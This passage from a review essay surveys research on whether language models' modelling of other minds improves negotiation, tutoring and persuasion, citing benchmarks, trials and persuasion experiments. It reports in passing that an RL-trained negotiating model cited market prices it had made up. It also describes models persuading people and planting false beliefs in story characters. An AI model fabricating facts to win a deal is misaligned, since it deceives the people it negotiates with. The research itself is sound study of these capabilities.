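The scaffold, which asked for reasoning about the other side, made the untrained model worse in every game. Training on that reasoning did help. Leaving it out of the training examples lowered the average from 0.546 to 0.500, or about 8%. This drop is best read as an upper limit on the effect of reasoning about the other side specifically, because there was no control with an equal amount of reasoning about something else. More than half of the drop came from the secondhand price game.

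The untrained model identified the other side's preferences 62% of the time and predicted the other side's next action about 54% of the time. Training on the reasoning raised accuracy on preferences to only 63% to 71%, but raised accuracy on actions by about 30 percentage points. The trained versions that predicted actions better also negotiated better, while accuracy on preferences had little relation to negotiation results.

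This does not show that predicting actions is what matters. Hua and colleagues give no figure for the correlation, and accuracy on preferences varied so little that any effect of it would have been hard to see. Better training could also have improved both predictions and results independently. Comparing a version trained only to infer preferences with one trained only to predict actions would help, but they don't report doing this. The two skills are also connected, since de Weerd and colleagues' first-order agents predict what a partner will do from what the partner seems to want.

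The small model did even better in the main part of the study, where training rewarded the quality of the final deal. It used no scaffold, but in the secondhand price game it learned by imitation before the reward training. By our calculation, these versions averaged 0.584 on the same four games. They may have learned to model the other side without writing it down, but many of the changes in their behavior look like general bargaining habits. In the secondhand price game, the untrained buyer mentioned its own target price in 53% of its messages, which fell to 1% after the imitation stage. After the reward training, its opening offer was below its target in 78% of games, up from 3%. Some of its new arguments cited market prices it had made up.

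### Wrong beliefs and unused beliefs

Getting better at using beliefs about the other side won't help a negotiator much if those beliefs are wrong. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 160 negotiations between language models from two unnamed families. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible outcomes each, so the researchers could score all 3,125 possible deals. One issue was compatible, meaning both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they did.

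The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but their deals lost an average of 20.5% of the joint value, the total that both sides could have gained. A random deal acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1%, only 3.6 percentage points more. On the compatible issue, where both sides wanted the same thing, the models missed the best outcome in 76.6% of deals, about as often as random choice would.

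When questioned afterwards, the models identified the other side's top priority only 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of their correct answers may not have come from the conversation. Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a model playing an uninvolved reader and changed only the reader's own interests. The reader identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when their interests matched and 51.6% when they were opposed. It was partly projecting its own preferences, much as models playing Decrypto attributed their own knowledge to an opponent.

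When models understood each other better, they reached only slightly better deals. The half of negotiations with better mutual understanding lost 20.0% of joint value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. The models may have made poor use of what they knew, or even those in the better half may have known too little to improve their deals much. The comparison also covers a narrow range, and the researchers measured beliefs only after the deal.

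To find out whether a model negotiates badly because its beliefs are wrong or because it uses them poorly, researchers can give it the right beliefs and see what changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* with TERMS-Bench, in which 13 language models haggle over a single price with a simulated buyer or seller. The simulated side has a hidden type, made up of the worst price it will accept, how urgently it wants a deal, and whether it is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed formulas determine its moves, and a language model only puts them into words. The researchers could therefore calculate a near-optimal strategy and measure how far each model fell short.

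Giving a model the exact probability of each type, based on everything that had happened so far, closed 1% of this gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Giving it the true type closed the whole gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 and about 71% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 2% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

So the three stronger models could use knowledge of the other side to make better offers when that knowledge was certain, but had much more trouble with probabilities. This limits what can be concluded from the Salesforce study. Haggling over a single price may make the knowledge easy to use. A buyer who knows that the seller will accept $200 only has to hold out for a price near $200, whereas a buyer who knows how the seller ranks ten terms still has to work out a trade. Another possible explanation is that the three stronger models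 are newer than Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Separating these explanations would require running the car negotiation with current models.

The results within TERMS-Bench are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that, in further experiments, leading models closed "only a limited fraction" of the gap even when they could see hidden information. In the main experiment, the models' estimates of the other side's type did not become more accurate over ten rounds, and more accurate estimates did not reliably go with better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the least accurate, captured more of the available value.

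All 13 models did worse when their simulated counterpart's messages reflected its real attitude than when the messages were noncommittal, though for some models the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that friendly messages led models to concede too much.

The evidence suggests that predicting the other side helps in negotiation, though how much it helps varies a great deal. The Salesforce results on contracts with many terms fit the idea that current models gain little from beliefs they cannot turn into offers, but that idea is only partly right. In the audit, the beliefs themselves were often wrong, and in TERMS-Bench, strong models gained a lot from knowing the other side's type for certain.

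### How far a fixed rule gets

Some negotiation is possible without a model of the opponent. TERMS-Bench includes three simple rules for making offers. The best of them moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit with each offer, without estimating what the other side wants or will do. When a deal was possible, this rule captured an average of 39% of the range between the two sides' limits, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the language models, and 19% for GPT-4o-mini.

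If all of Claude's advantage over the rule came from mind-modeling, Claude would lose (69 − 39) / 69, or about 44%, of its score without it. The loss is probably smaller, because the rule is crude and a better one might also do well without modeling the opponent. The SocialRL results suggest that a better rule could include making a low first offer and keeping the buyer's limit private. In a marketplace game where the model bought from a seller, the untrained model's first offer averaged 96% of the most it was willing to pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or its budget. After training, its first offer averaged 36% of the limit, and it almost never revealed the limit. Its share of the available value rose from 17% to 84%.

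A buyer can use the rules of opening low and keeping their limit private with any seller. Someone had to understand sellers to think of these rules, or a training process had to discover that they work, but applying them takes little insight into the particular seller. GPT-5.5 captured 98.5% of the value in the same game without the special training, so negotiating a single price may no longer be a hard enough test for the best models. Knowing the other side's priorities helps more in deals with many terms, but none of these studies compares a well-designed fixed rule with a current model on such a deal.

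## Tutoring: tracking what a student knows

A tutor has to estimate what a student understands, often when the student can't say. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 36 studies that found an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations (SD) from human tutoring, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. But experiments that keep the lessons the same and change only how well they fit the student have mostly found small gains or none, so an accurate picture of the student may not explain much of tutoring's benefit.

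### What a tutor has to work out

Asher and colleagues taught adults to write equations for word problems. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one of the two sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but one participant wrote x + 2y = 500.

To help, a tutor needs to know whether the participant can find the perimeter of a plain rectangle. The AI tutor in the study asked, and the participant could. Their next message showed the actual mistake, which was removing a whole side because of the gate. Another student might write the same equation after forgetting that a rectangle has four sides, or by copying an earlier problem in which one side ran along a river. Each mistake would need a different explanation. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) addresses this problem of different lines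 of reasoning leading to the same wrong answer.

The tutor also has to judge whether help would teach the student or do the thinking for them. Telling the participant to subtract 10 would have produced the right equation at once, but they might not have understood why. The best choice depends on how close the student is to finding the answer alone, which can change from one message to the next.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

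Computer tutors existed long before language models, and many used Bayesian knowledge tracing to track what students had mastered. *StanBKT* (2026) credits this method to Corbett and Anderson (1994). The method assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill, and uses the student's right and wrong answers to estimate the probability of mastery.

It needs four probabilities for each skill. Initial knowledge is the chance that a student has mastered the skill before starting. Learning (T) is the chance that a student who has not mastered it will master it while working on a problem. Slip (S) is the chance that a student who has mastered it answers wrongly, and guess (G) is the chance that a student who has not mastered it answers correctly.

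If L is the current estimate of mastery, a right answer changes it to

M = L × (1 − S) / [L × (1 − S) + (1 − L) × G]

The top line is the chance that the student has the skill and doesn't slip. The bottom adds the only other way to get the answer right, which is to guess. A wrong answer changes the estimate to

M = L × S / [L × S + (1 − L) × (1 − G)]

In both cases the student may also have learned something from the problem, so the estimate for the next one is

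new L = M + (1 − M) × T

In an invented example, initial knowledge is 0.40, slip 0.10, guess 0.20 and learning 0.10. After a right answer, M is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises the estimate to 0.775. If the next answer is wrong, M is 0.0775 / (0.0775 + 0.18), or about 0.30, and the learning step raises it to 0.37, close to where the estimate began. Two right answers would have raised the estimate to about 0.95, and the tutor might have moved on to another skill. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) describes deciding when to move on as the usual purpose of the estimate.

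This method models very little of a student's mind. It represents whether a student knows something, but not what the student believes instead, so it would treat everyone who wrote x + 2y = 500 alike. The standard version also assumes that every student learns, slips and guesses at the same rates. It works badly where even good students fail at first. In programming, for instance, a typing error can spoil the first attempt, and the method might never count any student as having mastered anything.

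### The same lessons with and without adaptation

Researchers can test how much a tutor's model of the student matters by removing it and keeping the lessons. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 earlier experiments on teaching software that adapts to the student. In ten of them, the only comparison was with random selection of material, and six of those ten found at least some benefit from adaptive selection. But random selection is a weak comparison, since any teacher would put easy problems before hard ones.

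Seven other experiments compared test scores under adaptive selection with scores under a sequence set by an expert or a simple rule, such as steadily rising difficulty. Five found no significant difference, one had mixed results, and one, with 265 second-graders, found a benefit. The seven had 69 to 400 students each. With 100 students in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 SD, so several of these experiments could easily have missed a modest gain. Some of the other experiments were far larger but did not hold the content fixed. For example, a trial of the algebra program Cognitive Tutor had 18,700 high school students and compared the program with schools' existing courses.

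Chung and colleagues ran a trial large enough to detect a smaller effect, in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The 770 students in the main analysis had the same lessons and AI chatbot. About half solved practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem using its model of the student's starting level, highest attainable level and speed of learning. It updated this model using signals such as a language model's estimate of how many serious attempts the student had made and how productively they had used the chatbot.

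The adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam without AI. Beginners gained 0.215 SD and students with some Python experience gained almost nothing, though the difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The overall gain was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers included final-year students, for whom the algorithm had started late.

The adaptive group averaged about 35.5 points out of 100 and the fixed group 31.8, so removing the adaptation lowered the score by about 10%. This is best read as an upper limit on the drop that comes specifically from no longer matching problems to what students know. Students in the adaptive group finished no more problems than the others, but they got harder ones on average and spent more time on them. In their analysis, Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement, but they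 didn't assign engagement at random, so they can't be sure it caused the gain. Students may have kept working because the algorithm matched problems to their knowledge, or just because the problems were harder. Researchers could test this by giving some students the sequences the algorithm had chosen for others, which would keep the same mix of problems but remove the fit to the student.

Asher and colleagues varied the feedback instead of the order of problems. They recruited 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for a fence along a river, and gave them three practice problems about other kinds of fence. After each attempt, one group saw only the right equation. A second group also saw a prewritten explanation of it. A third saw that explanation and, after an error, two or three sentences about the error from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the fourth group, Gemini asked guiding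 questions until the participant found the answer, or revealed it after six replies.

The personalized explanations had no detectable benefit over the generic ones, perhaps because they were added to an explanation that was already good. The group that received guiding questions scored 0.24 SD higher than the two explanation groups on harder versions of the practice problems (p = 0.048). It did no better on a new river problem or on one that combined several skills, and it spent 13.3 minutes practicing, compared with about 7 for the others.

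That gain may not have come from modeling the student. In the conversation about the dog daycare, Gemini first asked for the perimeter of a yard with no gate, a question that would suit almost anyone. It responded to this participant's reasoning only later, when it asked whether the gate took up the entire side. The experiment had no group that received a fixed series of questions, so it did not measure how much such responses add.

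Another trial did find a benefit from adapting feedback. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), 269 trainee teachers in Germany explained their views on a fictional colleague's recommendation about a student. Adaptive feedback improved their justifications more than static feedback did, but the effect was small (f² = 0.017), with the type of feedback accounting for less than 2% of the variation in quality.

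### Trials of language-model tutors

Most trials of AI tutors compare them with a class or a textbook, so they test the whole product rather than its model of the student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors. Only 20 included an explicit model of the student, and only 9 of those also had an explicit teaching strategy, decisions based on the student model and a measured outcome.

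In a trial at Harvard in 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues taught 194 physics students two topics, surface tension and fluid flow. Each student learned one in class and the other at home with a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports preliminary results in which students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes, and learned about twice as much from the AI lessons.

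Much of the tutor's information about students came from their teachers and the lesson design. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin gave the tutor the solutions and the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, and instructed it to reveal one step at a time. Students also worked at their own pace, so they did some of the adapting themselves. Jill Barshay, who interviewed Kestin and wrote the article for The Hechinger Report, adds that he did not think the AI models of 2024 were good at anything that required knowing a lot about a person, such as which metaphor might work for them.

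Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describe a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students practiced mathematics with their textbooks and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 (GPT Base), or with a version that gave hints instead of answers (GPT Tutor). They then took an exam without help. During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that the GPT Tutor group did about as well on the exam as the textbook group.

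GPT Tutor's information about students also came from teachers, who described common mistakes and how to respond to them, according to Edutopia. It was instructed not to give answers away, so it did not have to judge when a particular student was ready for one. This general rule may have been enough to prevent the harm. But GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, while GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so we can't attribute the difference to the rule alone.

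Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, wrote the prompts for interactive homework sessions with high school students learning English. As in the Harvard trial, the improvement they found could come from a well-designed lesson as much as from anything GPT-4 inferred about a student.

A longer trial left more of the diagnosis to the AI. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), whose results Asher and colleagues summarize, studied Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools. Standardized test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, roughly what a separate study found for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without generative AI.

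Khanmigo had to infer misconceptions from what students wrote, but most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The median student used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Even a tutor that was excellent at modeling students' minds would have had little information about what they misunderstood. The trial is therefore better evidence of how students use an optional chatbot than of how much a good student model could help.

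### Diagnosing misconceptions and imitating students

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five small open-weight models identify the misconceptions behind student errors. For each of 220 examples, the models chose from a list of 55 misconceptions, mostly in algebra. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 54.5% of the time, and the weakest was right no more than 25.5% of the time. Random guessing would score less than 2%.

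The models were also poor at telling whether a student had made a mistake at all. On a dataset in which three quarters of the answers were correct, seeing the whole conversation instead of just the last answer made all five models less accurate and more likely to call any answer wrong.

Lee and colleagues then had models tutor a student simulated by GPT-5-mini. They compared telling the tutor the student's real misconception with telling it a deliberately wrong one, and the success rate was nearly the same either way. The tutors may not have used the diagnosis, in which case a more accurate one would not have helped.

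But the simulated student may have been too easy to teach. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven models of up to 120 billion parameters and found that models told to hold a misconception tended to abandon it at any sign of correction and work out the right answer from their own knowledge. If GPT-5-mini did the same, it would have reached the right answer no matter what the tutor said. Lee and colleagues could not responsibly repeat their own test with real students, because that would mean giving a struggling student's tutor a false diagnosis.

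Results from small models without special training also understate what is possible. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, found that further training on the task improved diagnosis and could help models outperform larger commercial ones.

To imitate a weaker student, a model must set aside what it knows. Models playing Decrypto failed to do this when they predicted an opponent's guesses. Large models can now do it for a single question. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), they answered questions about short programs as a beginner with a given misconception would, and Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Imitating a whole student is harder. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models told to answer at a given level of proficiency still did too well. *StudentSim*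 (2026) cites teachers who found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and inconsistent from one message to the next.

These results suggest that strong models can reason from a misconception once somebody has named it. Lee and colleagues' diagnosis test measures the opposite skill, inferring the misconception from the error, which a tutor needs more often. They did not report results on that test for the strongest current models.

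### How much practice and feedback explain

A skeptic could argue that students learn mainly from clear explanations, practice and feedback, and that these can be the same for everyone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* supports this view. In an experiment with 274 people, those who saw mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The paper describes tailoring responses to each student as a feature that later systems could add.

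Asher and colleagues' results support only part of the argument. Practice with the right answer seems to have produced much of the improvement, since adding an explanation brought no significant further gain, even though participants rated the explanations as helpful. Average scores on the river type of problem rose from 15% to 64%, by similar amounts in all four groups, although none of the practice problems was of that type. But part of the rise may have come from seeing the same kind of problem twice, and the study had no group without practice for comparison.

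Comparing models also provides some indirect evidence. A meta-analysis of studies in universities, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in how much students learned with different versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 solved far more of Kosinski's false-belief tasks than its predecessors. If tutoring depended heavily on mind-modeling, we might expect students to learn more with GPT-4. However, the studies differed in many other ways, and a model has little chance to use the ability if its instructions or its students don't call for it.

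Teaching everyone the same way still requires people to model minds. A teacher who writes a good generic explanation has to anticipate what students will get wrong, and each student has to work out which part applies to their own mistake. People do this modeling instead of the machine, as they do when they write a software specification. The teachers who gave GPT Tutor information about common mistakes did this too.

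Human tutoring had an effect of 0.32 SD, compared with less than 0.1 for Khanmigo. Human tutors may have done better because they understood the student better. But they can also see when a student has stopped working and step in, while Khanmigo mostly waited for messages. The figures also come from different students and tests, so we can't use them to determine how much either advantage matters.

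A more informative trial would give every student the same AI tutor, amount of time and number of exchanges. The tutor would see the student's own record, another student's record of similar length, or no record. Including another student's record would show whether any benefit came from knowing the student or just from having more material. None of these trials with real students made that comparison. They also provide little evidence about students with unusual misconceptions, which teachers are less likely to have anticipated and for which individual diagnosis should matter most.

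## Persuasion: does knowing the listener help?

When researchers give a language model facts about its listener, its average effect on opinions grows only a little, if at all. Knowing about the listener matters much more in experiments where the persuader has to lead one person to a particular choice and can fail by saying the wrong thing.

A persuader may know nothing about the listener and use whatever works on most people. It may have a profile of facts such as age, politics or personality. Or it may learn from the conversation what the listener believes and why. A cancer charity, for example, could send everyone the same appeal or write a different one for religious readers. In a conversation, it might learn that one donor suspects the money never reaches researchers, and answer that suspicion. Doing so requires representing something this donor believes, whereas a profile can be used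 with only general patterns, such as which appeals religious people tend to like.

### Giving the persuader a profile

Early studies had conflicting results on whether microtargeting, or fitting messages to data about their recipients, works with language models. Matz, Teeny and colleagues found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 tailor political messages using up to nine facts about each person. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, these messages were no more effective on average than one well-written message for everyone.

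A newer pair of experiments also tested what happens when the profile is wrong. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed 1,300 people short social media posts asking for donations to charities. GPT-4.5 or a human writer had written each post for a general audience, for readers of the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or for readers with the opposite profile. Participants could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. The wrong profile hurt in the first experiment, and the right one helped in the second. Posts for the opposite profile are a useful control because they are still tailored, but to the wrong reader. However, a post written for young, left-wing, non-religious women may put off an older religious conservative man, so the first result doesn't show that the right profile works better than a general-audience post.

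The best-known evidence that a profile of the listener helps persuasion comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

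Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the profile than when it was a human without it. GPT-4 without the profile raised the odds by 22%, which could be chance. The profile did not detectably help human debaters, perhaps because they had so little time to use it.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the profile than without it (P = 0.04). In September 2026, their *Author Correction* changed the figure to P = 0.07. The estimated benefit of the profile is a 49% increase in the odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. GPT-4 with a profile beat ordinary people, but the profile may not have been the reason, because the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

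### A study large enough to detect small effects

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

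The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. The other two methods added nine facts about the participant, such as age and party, and used all these data for training. One trained the model itself, and the other trained a reward model, a second model that picks the most persuasive of several candidate replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, less than other changes did, and no personalization method added more than 1 point.

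| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so taking personalization away would cost roughly 0.43 / 9.4, or 5% of the effect.

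The more persuasive models tended to make more factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Some techniques that focus more on the listener were less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These included moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

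A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), directly tested how much volume matters. It found that AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters did. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it reply as slowly as a person, its effect fell by about 30%, from about 13.8 points to about 9.6, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting length and speed therefore reduced the AI's effect far more than removing personalization did in the 2025 study, although the two studies used different models and issues.

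But the 2025 comparison doesn't cleanly separate modeling minds from other factors. One reward model was trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion, given the conversation so far. That is a prediction about a particular listener's beliefs, though the study classifies it as training rather than personalization. The reward model also favored replies with more claims, so we can't tell how much of its 2.32 points came from anticipating how listeners would react.

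### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare personalization with different baselines. The 81% figure from the debates compares GPT-4 with people, so it includes GPT-4's other advantages. When the baseline is GPT-4 without a profile, the estimate falls to 49%. A well-written generic message is hard to beat because its writer has already considered what most readers care about.

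Studies also measure different outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Tailoring may likewise make a message seem more persuasive without changing what people think or do.

The length of the exchange may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, knowing which argument suits the listener could help a lot. They suspect that the profile affected which issues GPT-4 raised more than how it wrote. Choosing the right argument in advance matters less when a model makes 25 claims in a conversation, as GPT-4o did when told to use facts. But length can't be the whole explanation, because profiles don't reliably help in short messages.

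Demographic facts may also be too crude to predict what someone thinks about school uniforms. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that tailoring to a profile with facts such as religious belief could shift opinions more than tailoring to the listener's previous answer alone. But simulated listeners may respond to such tailoring more readily than people do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the listener's own reasons, which should be more useful than demographics, and still found a gain of less than a point.

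A likely explanation is that models without these data learned much the same things from the conversation. If someone says they oppose a new railway because of its cost, almost any model will reply about the cost. Turning personalization off removes only what the model knew before the conversation began, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of having that information in advance. The total benefit of knowing the listener could be much larger.

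Conversation persuades better than fixed text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI assistant persuaded participants in 42% of conversations but only 17% of the time with a fixed hint.

Conversation can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a study in which Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot respond to those reasons. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that belief fell by about 21%. These results may be due to the chatbot addressing what each person actually believes. But a conversation can also contain more facts than a short message and hold people's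 attention for longer, and these comparisons don't show which of these differences matters.

### A game that punishes saying too much

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game in which flooding the listener with facts doesn't work. A persuader and a target consider three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects and has its own likes and dislikes.

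The target is a simple program that always chooses the proposal that best fits its preferences, given the information it has. It reports that information and its preferences truthfully, but only when asked. The persuader cannot lie to it.

Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target dislikes fast development, likes public trust and currently favors C. The persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But B slows development and also raises public trust, so if the persuader reveals this too, the target will choose B. In every game, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and avoid revealing two others. If it draws n facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

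P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never drawing a harmful fact. The part in brackets is the chance that the remaining draws include both helpful facts. The result is highest at six draws, when it is only 7.5%.

The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the revealed version of the game, but has to find out in the hidden version. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, with people. They then replaced the programmed target with human targets, who followed either assigned preferences or their own. The table shows how often the target chose what the persuader wanted.

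| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, hiding the target's mind reduced o3's score from 65 to 6, a drop of about 91%. o3 could often work out which facts to reveal when it was given the target's preferences, but it was bad at discovering them. When the target's mind was hidden, people asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts.

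The models may have failed partly because they didn't ask questions. In the 2025 study, an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, also did no better than chance in the hidden game. When the researchers made it choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, it won 80% of the time, though in only 20 games. The coding agents in SWE-Clar similarly stopped asking questions before they had learned what the client wanted.

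People were much easier for o3 to persuade than the program was. It won 51% of the hidden games against people with assigned preferences while asking fewer than one question every two games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts it revealed would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People could volunteer what they cared about, so o3 had less need to ask. Some may also have accepted o3's proposal when it tied with their first choice, whereas the program kept its first choice in a tie.

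Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without using theory of mind to plan what to say. They accept that o3 may have failed against the program for other reasons, such as weak multi-step planning or a poor fit with an uncooperative partner. Their last experiment suggests that knowing the listener can help a great deal. With people who used their own preferences, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see their survey answers about those preferences. But this result comes from only 23 games in which the answers were hidden and 18 in which o3 could see them, and the difference is no longer significant when the researchers exclude fewer games.

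### Planting beliefs through actions

A persuader can also change beliefs without arguing, by controlling what people see. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false-belief task. In a task of this kind, the model has to make Sally believe that her marble is somewhere it is not, rather than predict where she will look for it. The model can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects while they are away. Some goals are second order, such as giving one character a false belief about what another believes, and a task can combine up to three goals.

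GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. Its success varied more than theirs when the same tasks took place in a different setting, such as a hotel instead of a hospital.

Slater and colleagues also gave the models finished stories with the same structure and asked what the characters believed. By our calculation, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 77% to 84% of the stories with false beliefs. When the models had to create false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded in 80% of tasks, but the other three succeeded in only 34% to 48%. Those three models' gap between describing beliefs and producing them resembles the gap that Gu and colleagues found between inferring a belief and using it.

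GPT-5's success doesn't contradict o3's failure in MindGames. Slater and colleagues' characters always go where the model sends them, and their beliefs depend only on what they witness. The model doesn't have to discover anything by asking, so the task is closer to the revealed game than the hidden one. The task also involves only beliefs, whereas a persuader usually has to deal with what people want. And GPT-5 is newer than o3, so it might do better at the hidden game too.

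### Influencing a group

In a group, a remark that reassures one person may annoy another. Liang and Nakamura (2026) tested language models on this in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, using 1,200 invented situations, each with four characters and five connected scenes. The multiple-choice questions were about what one character should say next to support another, how the group would react, and why. Five graduate students averaged 76.6%, and the language models averaged 22.4%.

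The best model, GPT-4o, scored 62% to 77% on choosing what to say, not far below the students' 73% to 86%. It scored only 33% to 41% on predicting and explaining the effects, while the students scored 75% to 79%. GPT-4o could often choose suitable words without being able to predict or explain their effects, which fits the idea that a model can influence people by relying on familiar patterns.

These scores are weak evidence about current models, because all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. One model scored only 4%, which suggests it had trouble with the answer format. A language model wrote the storylines that determine the right answers, so the benchmark measures agreement with an invented plot rather than influence over real people.

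### Average opinions and particular choices

The political conversations and MindGames set the persuader different tasks, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In a study of average opinion, a shift by any participant counts, and an argument that leaves someone unmoved does little harm. A model can offer many facts, and each listener can respond to the ones that matter to them. In MindGames, the persuader succeeds only if the target, a program, makes one particular choice. One fact too many can lose the game, so the persuader needs to know what the target believes and wants.

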